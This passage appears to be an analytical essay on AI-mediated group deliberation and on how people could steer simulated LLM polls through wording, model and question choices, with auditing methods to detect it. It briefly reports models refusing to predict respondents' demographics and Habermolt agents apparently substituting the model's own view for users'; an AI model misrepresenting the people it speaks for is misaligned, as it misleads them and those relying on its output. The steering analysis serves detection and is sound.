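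1. Each participant writes a short opinion on a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?"
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs. Participants then rank the best drafts themselves.
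5. Participants write critiques of the winning statement.
6. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions and critiques, and the group ranks those. Finally, participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

In Tessler's 2024 paper, participants preferred the AI system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only shared their opinions. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they found that the predicted vote was the main reason people endorsed the statements, so it seems to matter more than the drafting.

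The system does not control the question. A group that considers "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" will not produce a statement about civics lessons unless someone brings them up. The system then searches for wording, since the drafts differ partly in how they phrase and combine the same opinions. The Schulze method offers some protection because adding near-identical drafts does not help or harm the position they express. Revel and Pénigaud mention this property as a reason for choosing the method.

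Choosing the draft that people are likely to endorse can also favor vague wording. Supporters and opponents of the zoning change might all accept "The city should add homes where streets can support them" while still disagreeing about the policy, because each side has different streets in mind. Flechtner similarly objects that high rankings cannot show whether participants took in each other's reasons or the model found phrasing acceptable to everyone. Measuring the Deliberative Reason Index before and after deliberation, as Flechtner proposes, could help distinguish the two.

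*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) is the developers' own assessment. They report that the original statements were informative, but accept that statements for much larger groups could become short and bland. They also report no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and changes in participants' beliefs. This is some evidence that the wording did not pull people towards one side, although giving different groups statements with the same content but different wording would test this more directly.

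The 2024 system weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers in the first statement, but gave minorities extra weight after the critiques. By contrast, summaries by language models often underrepresent minority views, according to the position paper *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026). Someone still has to decide how much weight a minority should get, and choosing a voting rule is one way to do that.

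For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest working in layers. With 1,000 residents, the system would write a statement for each of 100 tables of ten, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and then one for the whole group. Each resident's opinion would be rewritten three times, but residents could inspect every layer, which would make distortions easier to find than in a single summary of 1,000 opinions. Tessler and colleagues also warn that participants could misstate their views to influence the result, and say the system should not make binding policy.

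### Sending an AI representative

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments had to write opinions and read and rank group statements themselves. On Habermolt, a public website, an AI agent does this for each user. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the platform after 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It then joins deliberations on a schedule, writes a short opinion from the notes, ranks the proposed group statements and can add one of its own. The platform picks the winning statement by the Schulze method. Users can edit any of this at any time, and a weekly email asks them to check one thing their agent has done.

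Having AI agents state users' views adds a stage at which wording can change those views before anyone discusses them. The platform's prompt tells agents to open with a clear claim and forbids "however" and other hedges, to keep them from writing bland summaries of both sides. When users corrected their agents, they often softened the claims, for example by calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. The prompt is a likely cause of the stronger wording, but the corrections come from only 12 exchanges, and an email that singled out risky cases prompted about half of those.

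Agents that wrote from their notes alone also produced opinions more similar to one another than agents that had interviewed their users about the topic. The average similarity between two opinions in the same deliberation was 0.745 with notes alone and 0.649 with topic interviews, on a measure where 1 means identical. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Low and colleagues think the model's own view of the topic may be replacing the user's, though only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and those users may have differed from the rest.

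The drafting prompt also affects the group statement. In a side experiment on ten deliberations, a single model wrote a statement from all the opinions, using either a standard prompt or one that asked for specificity. On a 1-to-5 scale of readiness to become policy, the specific version scored 3.9 and the standard version 1.8 with one AI judge, and 2.9 and 1.4 with another. The judges differed more on representation. One rated the specific version as more representative of participants in 26 percent of clear-cut comparisons, and the other did so in 87 percent. Low and colleagues conclude that specific statements represent participants less well, but only the first judge's ratings support this. Because no people judged the statements, the size and even the direction of the effect on representation remain uncertain.

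Users could in principle catch an agent that misstates their views, but only 8 of the 91 users whose hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have checked what their agents submitted.

### From public statements to a model's principles

Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, used public input to train a model. About 1,000 Americans used the platform Polis to propose rules for an AI chatbot and vote on each other's proposals, contributing more than 1,100 statements and about 38,000 votes. On Polis, people respond to each statement with "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The software groups people who vote alike, so it can find statements that are popular in every group, not only in the largest one.

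The organizers removed duplicates, merged similar ideas and rewrote the successful statements as training principles in the form "Choose the response that…". In this kind of training, a model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the chatbot is then trained on those choices. On a standard test, the resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and it did about as well at language and mathematics.

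Participants voted on the original statements, but the model learned from the rewritten ones. Suppose most people agree with "The AI should not take sides in politics". An organizer could rewrite this as "Choose the response that avoids political topics" or "Choose the response that presents the main political positions fairly". The first would teach a model to decline a question about zoning, while the second would teach it to explain both sides. Both readings are plausible, and we cannot tell from the votes which one people meant.

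Merging statements raises a similar problem. A principle about "families" that combines "protect children" with "respect parents' choices" might have less support than either statement. Even a faithful rewrite changes the meaning a little when it replaces "should not", which sets a limit, with "choose the response that", which compares two options. For example, if both responses take sides, the model still has to pick one. A second vote on the rewritten principles would reveal changes that participants reject, but probably not every difference in how a model applies them.

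The original votes also depended on wording. Participants could vote down a good idea because it was clumsily worded, and the example statements the organizers supplied at the start showed them what sort of rule to propose.

### What a guarantee of fair representation covers

A single group statement hides disagreement, so Sara Fish and colleagues developed generative social choice, which produces a slate of several statements. As Revel and Pénigaud describe it, participants answer open-ended questions, and a language model writes a statement meant to please a group large enough to deserve its own. A model then predicts how each participant would rate the statement. The method assigns the statement to the people with the highest predicted ratings, sets those people aside and repeats the process with the rest until the slate is full.

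With n participants and k statements, a group of n/k people deserves a statement. For 100 residents and a slate of five, that is 20 people. The method mathematically guarantees a form of what voting theorists call justified representation. If 20 or more residents would all rate a statement missing from the slate at 5 or above out of 7, at least one of them must rate their assigned statement at 5 or above. The same holds for any other rating level. A cohesive minority of 20 therefore cannot go entirely unrepresented, however much the other 80 agree with each other.

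The proof assumes that the models can find the best statement for a group and predict ratings correctly. In practice, Fish and colleagues found that the drafting model did not adjust well enough to the size of the group its statement was meant to satisfy, so they had it write several candidates from different sets of opinions. Flechtner doubts that models can predict preferences well on contested topics. If they can't, the slate is fair only with respect to the preferences the model predicts for residents.

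Wording can also determine whether a group counts as cohesive. Suppose 24 residents want to allow small apartment buildings near train stations, but 12 would rate only a statement about rents highly and the other 12 only one about the climate. Neither statement reaches 20 supporters. A plainer statement about buildings near stations might get high ratings from all 24 and earn a place on the slate, but only if the model generates it.

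The guarantee does not cover the choice of question, even with perfect models. If the city asks "How should we end single-family zoning?", the 30 residents who want to keep the current rule may write about parking and building heights, because the question is about how to end it. The slate could then represent their answers fairly but omit their main objection.

### Whether discussion weakens framing

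Enríquez and colleagues argue that people's views change in deliberation because hearing different perspectives and having to justify their own views makes them reflect. If they are right, a frame should lose influence as people talk. Experiments partly support this. In 2003 James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had people read an article about campaign finance reform that emphasized either free speech or the power of special interests. Some participants then discussed the issue in groups. The framing effect survived discussion in groups where everyone had read the same article, but disappeared in groups that mixed readers of the two articles.

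Druckman found something similar in 2004 for equivalence framing, using problems like the one about lives saved and lives lost. The effects shrank or vanished when people also saw the opposite description, or discussed the problem with people who had. This fits Amsalem and Zoizner's finding that competing frames have small effects.

These experiments support deliberation only where participants arrive with different frames. To see why, suppose that average support for the zoning change would otherwise be 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and that one briefing raises a reader's support by 6 points while another lowers it by 6. Suppose also that discussion moves everyone halfway towards the average of their room.

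| | Average before | Average after | Gap between readers of the two briefings, before | Gap after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the room reads each briefing | 50 | 50 | 12 | 6 |
| Everyone reads the favorable briefing | 56 | 56 | – | – |

Discussion halves the framing effect in the group with both briefings. In the other group, discussion does not reduce the 6-point shift that members share, but it brings their views closer together, so the biased result looks more like a consensus.

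Real discussion does more than average people's views. Residents know things about their city that no briefing mentions, and one person who raises a missing consideration can change the whole group's views. The framing effects in Druckman and Nelson's experiment also faded within days, so a briefing may matter less to residents who have followed the dispute for years. But participants in deliberations usually vote at the end of the session, before these effects have had time to fade, and many assemblies deal with subjects that participants have never thought about, so few of them can supply what the briefing leaves out.

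Discussion therefore works well against frames that divide participants but poorly against frames they all share. Including both sides in the briefing helps with the arguments the organizers know about. The remit question is harder to balance because every group usually gets the same one. In simulated groups, agents that run on the same model also share its associations and defaults, even when their personas disagree. If the city gave half its simulated agents one briefing and half the other, they might all still react to "single-family zoning" in the same way.

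## How the people who set the questions could steer the results

In a survey or a deliberation, the agenda-setter is whoever chooses the questions, their wording and order, or the options that people vote on. For the zoning change, this could be the planning department, a developer, a homeowners' group or a consultant working for one of them. An agenda-setter who wants a particular result does not have to falsify any answers, because each of these choices can shift the result and still look reasonable:

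| Choice | How it could raise support for the zoning change | What a reader of the result can usually check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | Ask about rents but not about parking | The questions the analyst published |
| Wording | "Allow small apartment buildings" | The final wording, but not the rejected ones |
| Order | Put a question about rising rents first | The order, if the analyst published the whole questionnaire |
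| Personas | Mention what residents pay in rent but not whether they own a home | A general description |
| Model and settings | Keep the model that shows the most support | The name of the model, perhaps |
| Reporting | Drop the refusals, or lead with the most favorable group | The published percentage |

### Chance, preference and search

Suppose an analyst reports that 59 percent of simulated residents support the change. The analyst could have got this figure honestly, by writing one reasonable question, running it once and reporting the result. In that case the wording was arbitrary, and the analyst never finds out what another wording would have produced.

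A motivated analyst runs a question, dislikes the result, notices a flaw in the wording and keeps revising the question until the result looks right. The analyst may be sincere, because every draft has some flaw and people look harder for flaws when a result surprises or disappoints them.

An adversary decides on the result first and then tests as many versions as the budget allows, looking for one that produces it.

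The honest analyst sees one result, the motivated analyst sees a handful, and the adversary sees how results vary across dozens or hundreds of versions, but the public sees a single percentage in every case. A company that hosts the model could in principle notice many nearly identical surveys in its logs, but an adversary can avoid this by running an open model on their own computer.

### What selection does to an estimate

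Suppose simulated support averages 48 percent over all acceptable wordings, and the results for individual wordings are independent of each other and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points. These numbers are invented.

An honest analyst who picks a wording arbitrarily has a 37 percent chance of picking one that shows a majority. The resulting error could be large for one city, but across many cities such errors would average out to zero. They are a form of variance, as in the earlier example of total survey error, whereas choosing a wording for the result it gives adds bias.

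A motivated analyst who stops at the first majority needs 2.7 tries on average and reports about 54 percent. An adversary who tries n wordings and keeps the most favorable one gets, on average,

48 + 6 × e(n)

where e(n) is the expected value of the largest of n random draws from a standard bell curve.

| Wordings tried | e(n) | Average of the best result | Chance that at least one shows a majority |
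| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 48.0% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 53.1% | 75% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 55.0% | 90% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 59.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 63.0% | Over 99.9% |

With 20 wordings, the highest result is about 11 points above the average, so 48 percent support becomes 59 percent. A homeowners' group that searched the same 20 wordings for the lowest figure would get about 37 percent. The two sides could then publish results that differ by 22 points, using the same simulated residents, and each could show that its question was fair.

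Selection can skew results even when every analyst is honest and has no preferred outcome. If 20 firms each run one simulation and a newspaper reports only the most striking result, the figure its readers see will also average about 59 percent.

The adversary can also search over other choices, such as which model to use. If four models differ by a standard deviation of 4 points, picking the most favorable one adds about another 4 points. When such effects add up, the adversary can find the best wording and the best model separately, which takes far fewer tests than trying every combination. But they do not always add up. In the affordable housing study by Cai and colleagues, two blocks of earlier questions together shifted answers much less than the sum of their separate effects.

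### Why simulation makes the search easier

Argyle and colleagues paid half a cent per query. At that price, testing 20 wordings on 1,000 simulated respondents each would cost $100. The same test with people would take 20,000 interviews. An adversary could save money by piloting each wording on only 100 people, but each result would then have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The best of the 20 wordings would appear about 14.6 points better than average, but about 6 of those points would be luck and would disappear in the full survey.

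With simulated respondents, the adversary can collect so many answers that chance has almost no effect on the result. A wording that produces a favorable result will then keep producing it, and an outsider who reruns the same configuration will also get about 59 percent. Reproducing a result is therefore no evidence that it wasn't cherry-picked.

Simulated pilots are also easier to hide than human ones, which involve interviewers, a panel company and respondents who may complain in public about a slanted question. Another language model can write the candidate wordings, so someone can run the whole search overnight without anyone else knowing.

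Several things limit what a search can achieve. Paraphrases tend to produce similar results, and if any two wordings correlate at 0.5, the best of 20 is on average about 8 points above the mean, instead of 11 if they were uncorrelated. Trying 100 wordings instead of 20 adds less than 4 points. The adversary could try more extreme wordings, but readers would probably object to a question such as "Should the city let working families have homes?" Where a model gives nearly everyone the same firm answer, as Kang's small model did, most rewording may change nothing.

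Checking the results against real people is a stronger limit on steering. If the city publishes a simulation showing 59 percent support and 46 percent vote yes in a referendum a month later, the simulation loses credibility whether or not anyone steered it. Many questions about public values are never checked this way.

An adversary can also use the simulation only to find a wording and then put that wording to real people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* warns of a related misuse, in which someone uses simulated publics to test manipulative messages at scale. The gain among people depends on how well simulated wording effects track human ones. If the two correlate at r and human results vary across wordings with a standard deviation of s, then the wording that scored best of 20 in the simulation raises the human result by about

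1.87 × r × s

With r = 0.5 and s = 4 points, the gain is 3.7 points. That is only a third of the simulated gain, but it would raise 48 percent to a majority of about 52 percent. The poll would also be harder to dismiss than a simulated one because it would have real respondents and an ordinary margin of error.

### The match with human data also depends on choices

An agenda-setter who needs evidence that the simulation works can select that evidence too. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins repeated the twelve-question study by Argyle and colleagues with 66 configurations, using the first 500 suitable respondents from the same 2016 election survey. Cummins measured how strongly each pair of variables, such as church attendance and vote choice, was related in the human data and in the simulated data. The correlation between the two sets of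 figures shows how well a simulation reproduces the human pattern.

Only 53 of the 66 configurations produced enough usable answers, partly because some models refused to predict a person's gender, age or race. Among those 53, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58, compared with 0.72 for the original GPT-3 sample. A vendor could therefore describe the same general method as an excellent match or a poor one by choosing which configuration to report.

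The top correlation of 0.84 is less impressive than it sounds because it must have come from a configuration that gave complete answers for fewer than 100 of the 500 respondents. Among configurations with complete answers for at least 100, the highest correlation was 0.78. The ranking also depends on the measure. At least one of the 53 new configurations beat the original sample on correlation, but the original sample had a lower average absolute error than all of them.

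Cummins's other study used 252 configurations to simulate 85 people who had answered two psychological scales, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings about Black and white Americans. Among the real people, the two scales correlated at 0.26. The simulated correlations ran from −0.40 to 0.78, a range wide enough to support almost any claim about how the two attitudes are related. With 85 people, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.11, so small differences between configurations may be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole range, which was just as wide among configurations with temperature at zero.

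An analyst who doesn't want to steer the results could pick the configuration that best matches some human data, but this choice is more trustworthy when the human sample is larger. With a small sample, the best match is mostly due to luck. Cummins tested this by splitting the human respondents into random halves. In the study of 85 people, the best configuration on one half missed the human correlation by only 0.003 on that half, but by 0.381 on the other. In the study of 500, the best configuration's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

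These results come from survey-style simulations with models that are now well behind the best. Cummins found no sign that the newer models in the set did better than the older ones, but we can't infer from that how current models would do.

### The risk of an error and the possibility of one

Someone who picks a configuration at random may well get the right answer, even if someone looking for a wrong one could easily find it. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured both possibilities for text annotation, in which a model sorts texts into categories, as when a city has a model sort residents' written comments into support and opposition. "Hacking" here means configuration choices that lead to a false conclusion.

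The team took 37 annotation tasks from published social science and tested 2,361 hypotheses, for instance that one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's. They had 18 models label the texts, with at least five prompts per task, and compared the conclusions from the models' labels with those from human labels.

Their "risk" is the chance of a wrong conclusion from a randomly chosen configuration. It gives equal weight to cases where the human labels show a difference and cases where they do not. The risk was about 31 percent for the best models and 50 percent for the smallest. Their "feasibility" is the share of hypotheses for which at least one configuration gives a particular wrong conclusion:

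| Wrong conclusion | Share of cases where some configuration produced it |
| --- | --- |
| A difference where the human labels show none | 94.4% |
| No difference where the human labels show one | 98.1% |
| A difference in the opposite direction | 68.3% |

The risk applies to an honest analyst, unlike the feasibility, which applies to an adversary. The figure of 94.4 percent means that someone willing to search could nearly always have found a false difference, not that 94.4 percent of such studies are wrong.

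When Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, the first two figures in the table fell to 69.7 and 68.1 percent. These models gave at least 35 configurations per task, and each model produced a false difference about 27 percent of the time on average. If the configurations' errors had been independent, at least one configuration would have produced a false difference almost every time. About four independent tries would be enough to produce a rate of 69.7 percent. The configurations evidently tend to fail on the same hypotheses, and in about 30 percent of the cases with no real difference, none of them produced a false one. The bell-curve arithmetic for wordings also assumes independence, so it too may exaggerate an adversary's power.

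The study also counts a conclusion as wrong whenever the model's labels and the human labels give results on opposite sides of the usual threshold for statistical significance, even if those results are almost the same. Error rates approached 70 percent near the threshold but remained substantial far from it.

The percentages do not apply to simulated polls, because labelling existing text is a different task from guessing what someone would say. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old. But the gap between risk and feasibility should exist wherever an analyst can choose among many configurations and report only one.

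### Choosing which questions to ask

The people who set the questions can also steer the results using only fair questions. A voting advice application asks voters for their views on policy and recommends the candidates whose answers are closest. Smartvote, the main one in Switzerland, asks up to 75 questions, and as many as a fifth of eligible voters used it in 2023. Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues studied how someone could manipulate its recommendations in *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025), using recorded answers from real voters and candidates in the 2019 and 2023 elections.

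Researchers defined a party's visibility as its share of the top recommended places. For each party, they then looked for the subset of existing questions that would raise its visibility most among voters in the canton of St. Gallen. The largest gain was 261 percent, which would take a party from 5 of every 100 top places to about 18. The Green party could gain 120 percent if the questionnaire contained only the 12 questions that suited it best.

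The bias in this experiment came entirely from which questions remained. No voter or candidate changed an answer, and every question came from a questionnaire that Smartvote's staff had written to be neutral and outside experts had checked. The zoning survey has the same weakness, because if the city combines ten answers into an index of support for new housing, it can raise the index by replacing a question about parking with one about homelessness.

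The people who set the questions can also steer the results by adding near-copies of a question. If a questionnaire asks a question and also its negation, the issue counts twice in the match. Near-identical wordings in a wording set cause the same problem.

Changing the order of Smartvote's questions raised a party's visibility by at most about 6 percent, but this figure covers only the effect of voters skipping later questions. About 96 percent of voters answer at the start and 87 percent at the end. Berdoz and colleagues moved each party's best questions to the front and deleted answers to match those rates. They did not model earlier questions changing the answers to later ones, which is how order shifted Gemini's short-video figure by 27 points in the Korean study. The comparison between 261 and 6 percent therefore shows that the choice of questions matters more than voters skipping some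 of them, but not that question order is harmless.

To choose questions this way, the manipulator needs to know how voters or candidates will answer, but a small sample may be enough. In a separate test, the team invented a candidate for Zurich and adjusted its answers to match as many voters as possible. With data from 1 percent of voters, the invented candidate reached the top places for 51.7 percent of voters, compared with 53.4 percent when the team used all the data. The most visible real candidate did so for 24.8 percent. A silicon sample might supply the information without any voters, but the team did not test whether simulated answers would be accurate enough.

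The team judged that manipulation through question selection was unlikely but would be serious. For the 2019 election, Smartvote started from more than 1,500 proposed questions and had experts and selected users review the draft, so many people would have had a chance to notice a slanted selection. When a consultant writes a simulated survey alone, nobody else reviews the questions.

### Choosing the order of the votes

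When a group decides between more than two options, the agenda-setter may be able to choose the winner by choosing the order of the votes. Suppose the city has three equal groups of residents, who rank three plans as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renters | Apartments near stations | Duplexes everywhere | Current rule |
| Younger homeowners | Duplexes everywhere | Current rule | Apartments near stations |
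| Older homeowners | Current rule | Apartments near stations | Duplexes everywhere |

The older homeowners prefer apartments to duplexes because few of them live near a station, while a duplex could appear next door.

Two thirds of residents prefer apartments to duplexes, two thirds prefer duplexes to the current rule, and two thirds prefer the current rule to apartments. Each group's ranking is consistent, but together the rankings form a majority cycle, so whichever plan wins, two thirds of residents would prefer the same alternative.

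If the city first holds a vote between two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the plan that enters last wins. An official who wants duplexes can hold the first vote between the current rule and apartments. The current rule wins and then loses to duplexes. A pollster can get a similar effect by asking about only one pair, and could truthfully report either "Two thirds prefer duplexes to the current rule" or "Two thirds prefer the current rule to apartments."

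Residents who think ahead can keep this order from producing duplexes. A win for the current rule in the opening vote leads to duplexes, so renters and older homeowners have reason to back apartments, which then beat duplexes. To get duplexes, the official would have to start with apartments against duplexes instead. Residents who think ahead would then choose duplexes, because apartments would lose to the current rule in the final vote. The order still decides the winner, but the official has to know how the residents will reason.

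The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that, under certain conditions, someone who controls the agenda can use a sequence of majority votes to move a group from any starting plan to any other, however extreme. His theorem assumes that plans differ on at least two dimensions, such as building height and parking, and that any combination is possible. It also assumes that each voter has an ideal plan and always votes for whichever of two plans is closer to it, without thinking ahead. Finally, every plan must be one that would lose a majority vote to at least one other plan.

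This invented example uses the same three groups. The renters' ideal is a height limit of 14 meters and 8 parking spaces per ten homes. The younger homeowners want 11 meters and 13 spaces, and the older homeowners want 8 meters and 8 spaces. One meter matters as much to each group as one parking space. The last three columns show how far each plan is from each group's ideal.

| Plan | Height limit | Parking spaces | Renters | Younger homeowners | Older homeowners |
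| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting plan | 11 m | 10 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Plan 1 | 8.5 m | 11.5 | 6.5 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Plan 2 | 13.4 m | 14.3 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| Plan 3 | 13.4 m | 1.8 | 6.2 | 11.5 | 8.2 |

Both groups of homeowners prefer Plan 1 to the starting plan. Renters and younger homeowners then prefer Plan 2 to Plan 1, and renters and older homeowners prefer Plan 3 to Plan 2. After three majority votes, the city has a plan that every group likes less than the one it started with.

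The agenda-setter's power depends on the theorem's conditions. If the plans differed only in height and each resident preferred heights closer to their ideal, no height could beat the middle resident's ideal, and the order of votes would matter much less. With two or more dimensions, an unbeatable plan exists only if the voters' ideals balance around it in a special way, which is unlikely. The agenda-setter also needs to know everyone's preferences, call as many votes as necessary and stop anyone from reopening an earlier plan. In the example, a single motion to return to the starting plan would pass unanimously. McKelvey later found that the results stay much closer to the center when voters think ahead.

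Silicon samples could make the knowledge condition easier to meet, because an official could ask simulated residents to rank hundreds of plans. However, several votes in the example are decided by differences of only 0.1 or 0.2, so a slightly inaccurate simulation could predict the wrong winner. Collecting full rankings and applying a rule such as the Schulze method would remove the effect of vote order, but someone would still choose which plans to include.

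### Whether anyone has done it

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of someone deliberately steering a simulated poll by trying different wordings or configurations until one gave the desired result. The known scandals involve invented data, altered human answers, or simulations presented as polls of people.

The closest case to a motivated analyst involved human respondents. In August 2026, the poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne (50+1) banned the Public Sentiment Institute, the firm that had mixed AI agents into a poll in March. The institute admitted that it had reassigned some supporters of Jay Collins to James Fishback in polling on Florida's primary for governor because it found Collins's support implausibly high. Fishback's campaign had paid the firm $1,575 for polling in June, although the firm stated that no campaign had sponsored a poll it released in August.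 The institute called the reassignment its own error.

Two other firms admitted to making up their results. Median Strategies did so in August 2026, describing its fake election polls as a social experiment. AAPOR (2026) reports that at least one news outlet and a political candidate had shared them. Wedgewood Polls made its admission in October. Greene (2026), in *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates*, reports that the *New York Times* had cited around 15 of Wedgewood's polls after asking who ran the firm, how it drew its samples and who paid for them. Wedgewood also gave fraudulent raw data to FiftyPlusOne, according to Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*.

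As for the Axios story about Aaru's output, nothing in Tangermann's account suggests that anyone had steered the result.

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that steering is rare, because much simulated research is private. A consultant could steer a campaign's internal simulation, and the public would see only the decisions based on it. Jennifer Stromer-Galley of Syracuse University, whom Karpas interviewed, worries that political leaders will ask AI what the public thinks and then repeat its answers back to the public. Steering may still be rare, since anyone prepared to lie can more easily invent a percentage than search for a configuration that produces it. A steered simulated poll also has limited public value while aggregators refuse to include it, and 50+1 rejects even AI-augmented predictions such as Aaru's.

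Steering also leaves less evidence than fabrication. FiftyPlusOne could catch Wedgewood because Wedgewood's respondents did not exist, and the Public Sentiment Institute had original answers that differed from the ones it reported. In a steered simulation, the model really did produce every published answer under the stated configuration, so only the discarded runs would show that someone had tried several configurations and chosen among them.

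## How to detect steering and correct wording error

An outsider usually cannot recover the runs that a publisher discarded. But anyone who knows the configuration can make new runs for as little as half a cent per answer and compare the published result with them.

### A rank test for the published wording

Suppose a consultant reports that 59 percent of simulated residents support a zoning change. An auditor independently writes 19 other wordings of the question, runs the simulation with those and the published wording, and ranks the 20 results by level of support.

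If only chance distinguishes the published wording from the auditor's 19, the 20 wordings are exchangeable. Each is equally likely to give the most favorable result, so the published wording ranks first 1 time in 20. Now suppose the consultant tried 20 wordings from the same pool and published the one with the most favorable result. All 39 wordings are equally likely to rank first, and the published wording beats the auditor's 19 whenever the top one is among the consultant's 20. The probability is 20/39, or about 51 percent. For a consultant who tried n wordings, it is n/(n + 19).

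| How the consultant chose the wording | Chance that it beats the auditor's 19 |
| --- | --- |
| Published the first one written | 5% |
| Published the best of 3 | 14% |
| Published the best of 5 | 21% |
| Published the best of 20 | 51% |
| Published the best of 100 | 84% |
| Stopped at the first majority | 14% |

The last row uses the invented figures from the earlier search example, where 37 percent of wordings show a majority. The best of 20 wordings almost always shows one, so the chance is 0.05/0.37, or about 14 percent. The test therefore catches an adversary about half the time and rarely catches a motivated analyst.

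Writing more wordings helps only a little. An auditor with 99 wordings could flag the published one if it ranked in the top five of all 100. This rule has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and catches a wording chosen as the best of 20 61 percent of the time. At that false-alarm rate, more wordings cannot raise the detection rate above 64 percent, because the best of 20 falls outside the top 5 percent of the pool with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent.

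Testing several polls by the same publisher helps more. Over ten unrelated polls, an honest publisher's wording has about a 1 percent chance of ranking first three or more times. The chance is about 95 percent if the publisher used the best of 20 wordings each time.

These calculations assume that no results tie and that sampling noise is negligible, but they do not assume a bell curve. Ties are likely when a model gives nearly every persona the same answer, as in Kang's audit. The auditor can break them at random, which makes steering harder to detect. Noise also makes steering harder to detect, but it does not cause extra false alarms as long as the auditor collects the same number of answers for every wording, reruns the published wording and ranks it by the new result. The rerun also keeps the auditor from mistaking a change in a hosted model for an effect of the wording.

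Exchangeability is harder to ensure. If the auditor's 19 wordings are near-copies of one sentence, a differently worded sentence from an honest consultant will score higher than all of them almost half the time.

A top rank shows that a wording is unusually favorable, but not why the publisher chose it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 publishers steer by publishing the most favorable of 20 wordings. The test flags about 26 of them and about 48 of the 950 honest publishers, so roughly two thirds of those flagged are honest. An honest publisher might also have copied a favorable wording from a ballot. A publisher who steers and knows about the test can publish the third most favorable of 20 wordings instead. In the invented example, that wording still gets about 55 percent support on average, but it beats all 19 of the auditor's wordings only 12 percent of the time.

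Analysts who compare two messages, with several wordings of each, can run a related check. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, took 50 ways of saying that a customer wants sneakers, split them into two halves and asked simulated shoppers whether they would be interested in buying the product. Both halves describe the same product, so a valid statistical test should find a difference only 5 percent of the time. In some setups, two standard tests found a difference more than 80 percent of the time. These tests assume that shoppers' answers are independent, but a paraphrase tends to move many shoppers in the same direction.

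Helm and Priebe's alternative pairs the wordings of the two messages and calculates one average difference per pair. It then randomly flips the signs of these differences many times to see how often chance gives an overall difference as large as the observed one. With five pairs there are only 32 sign patterns, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 6 percent, and reaching the usual 5 percent threshold takes at least six pairs. For a fixed number of answers, the test usually detected real differences more often with extra wordings than with extra repeats of the same ones.

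### What the rank test misses

All 20 wordings may share a frame. If they all describe the change as allowing homes and none describe it as ending a rule, the whole pool can favor the change, and a published wording that does too can still rank in the middle. To detect this, the auditor can have supporters write half of the wordings and opponents write the other half. Suppose the supporters' wordings average 54 percent and the opponents' average 44. A published result of 55 percent would then be ordinary for the supporters' wordings but unusually high for the opponents', and the auditor should report both comparisons. This method would not reveal a frame that both sides accept, such as the assumption that the city should decide zoning.

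The test also doesn't check how the topics were chosen. An agenda-setter who asks about rents and leaves out parking can pass by wording every question fairly. A fixed question bank makes it harder to steer a survey through the choice of topics. Someone assembles, say, 60 questions about housing before the dispute begins, and a public lottery picks ten of them for each survey. The people who write the bank can still slant it, and an old bank may have no question on a new issue. If earlier surveys used the same questions, a model may also have learned their results in training.

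If an auditor has a language model write the 19 wordings, and the consultant's candidates came from the same model, both sets will share any slant in how that model writes. The test can still detect that the consultant picked the best of the candidates. A model can also misunderstand the question. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Sol misread an incomplete survey question stem when rewriting it, and none of its five versions fitted the answer options. When the prompt included the options, all five did.

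People from both sides should write at least some of the wordings and approve the rest, because having a model check them is not enough. Rothschild and colleagues warn against relying only on language models to evaluate the work of language models, partly because models tend to rate text written by models more highly.

Finally, the test varies only the wording, so a consultant who searched over models or persona prompts would pass. A log of all runs would expose this by showing whether the 59 percent came from the only run or from one of 400. Rothschild and colleagues say that standard software for AI-driven surveys should include logs that nobody can alter, a way to replay runs, and version tracking. But a log covers only the system that keeps it, so the consultant could search on another system and then do a single run on the logged one.

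### Checking the wording on people

A split-ballot experiment can show whether the published wording also moves real residents. The earlier figure of about 3.92/δ² people in each arm, for a difference of δ, comes from the formula

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / δ²

Here 0.25 is the variance of a yes/no answer when support is near 50 percent, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80 percent chance of detection. Detecting a 5-point difference therefore requires about 1,570 people per arm. The costs below assume an invented price of $5 per interview.

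| Difference to detect | People per arm | Both arms | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 392 | 784 | $3,920 |
| 5 points | 1,568 | 3,136 | $15,680 |
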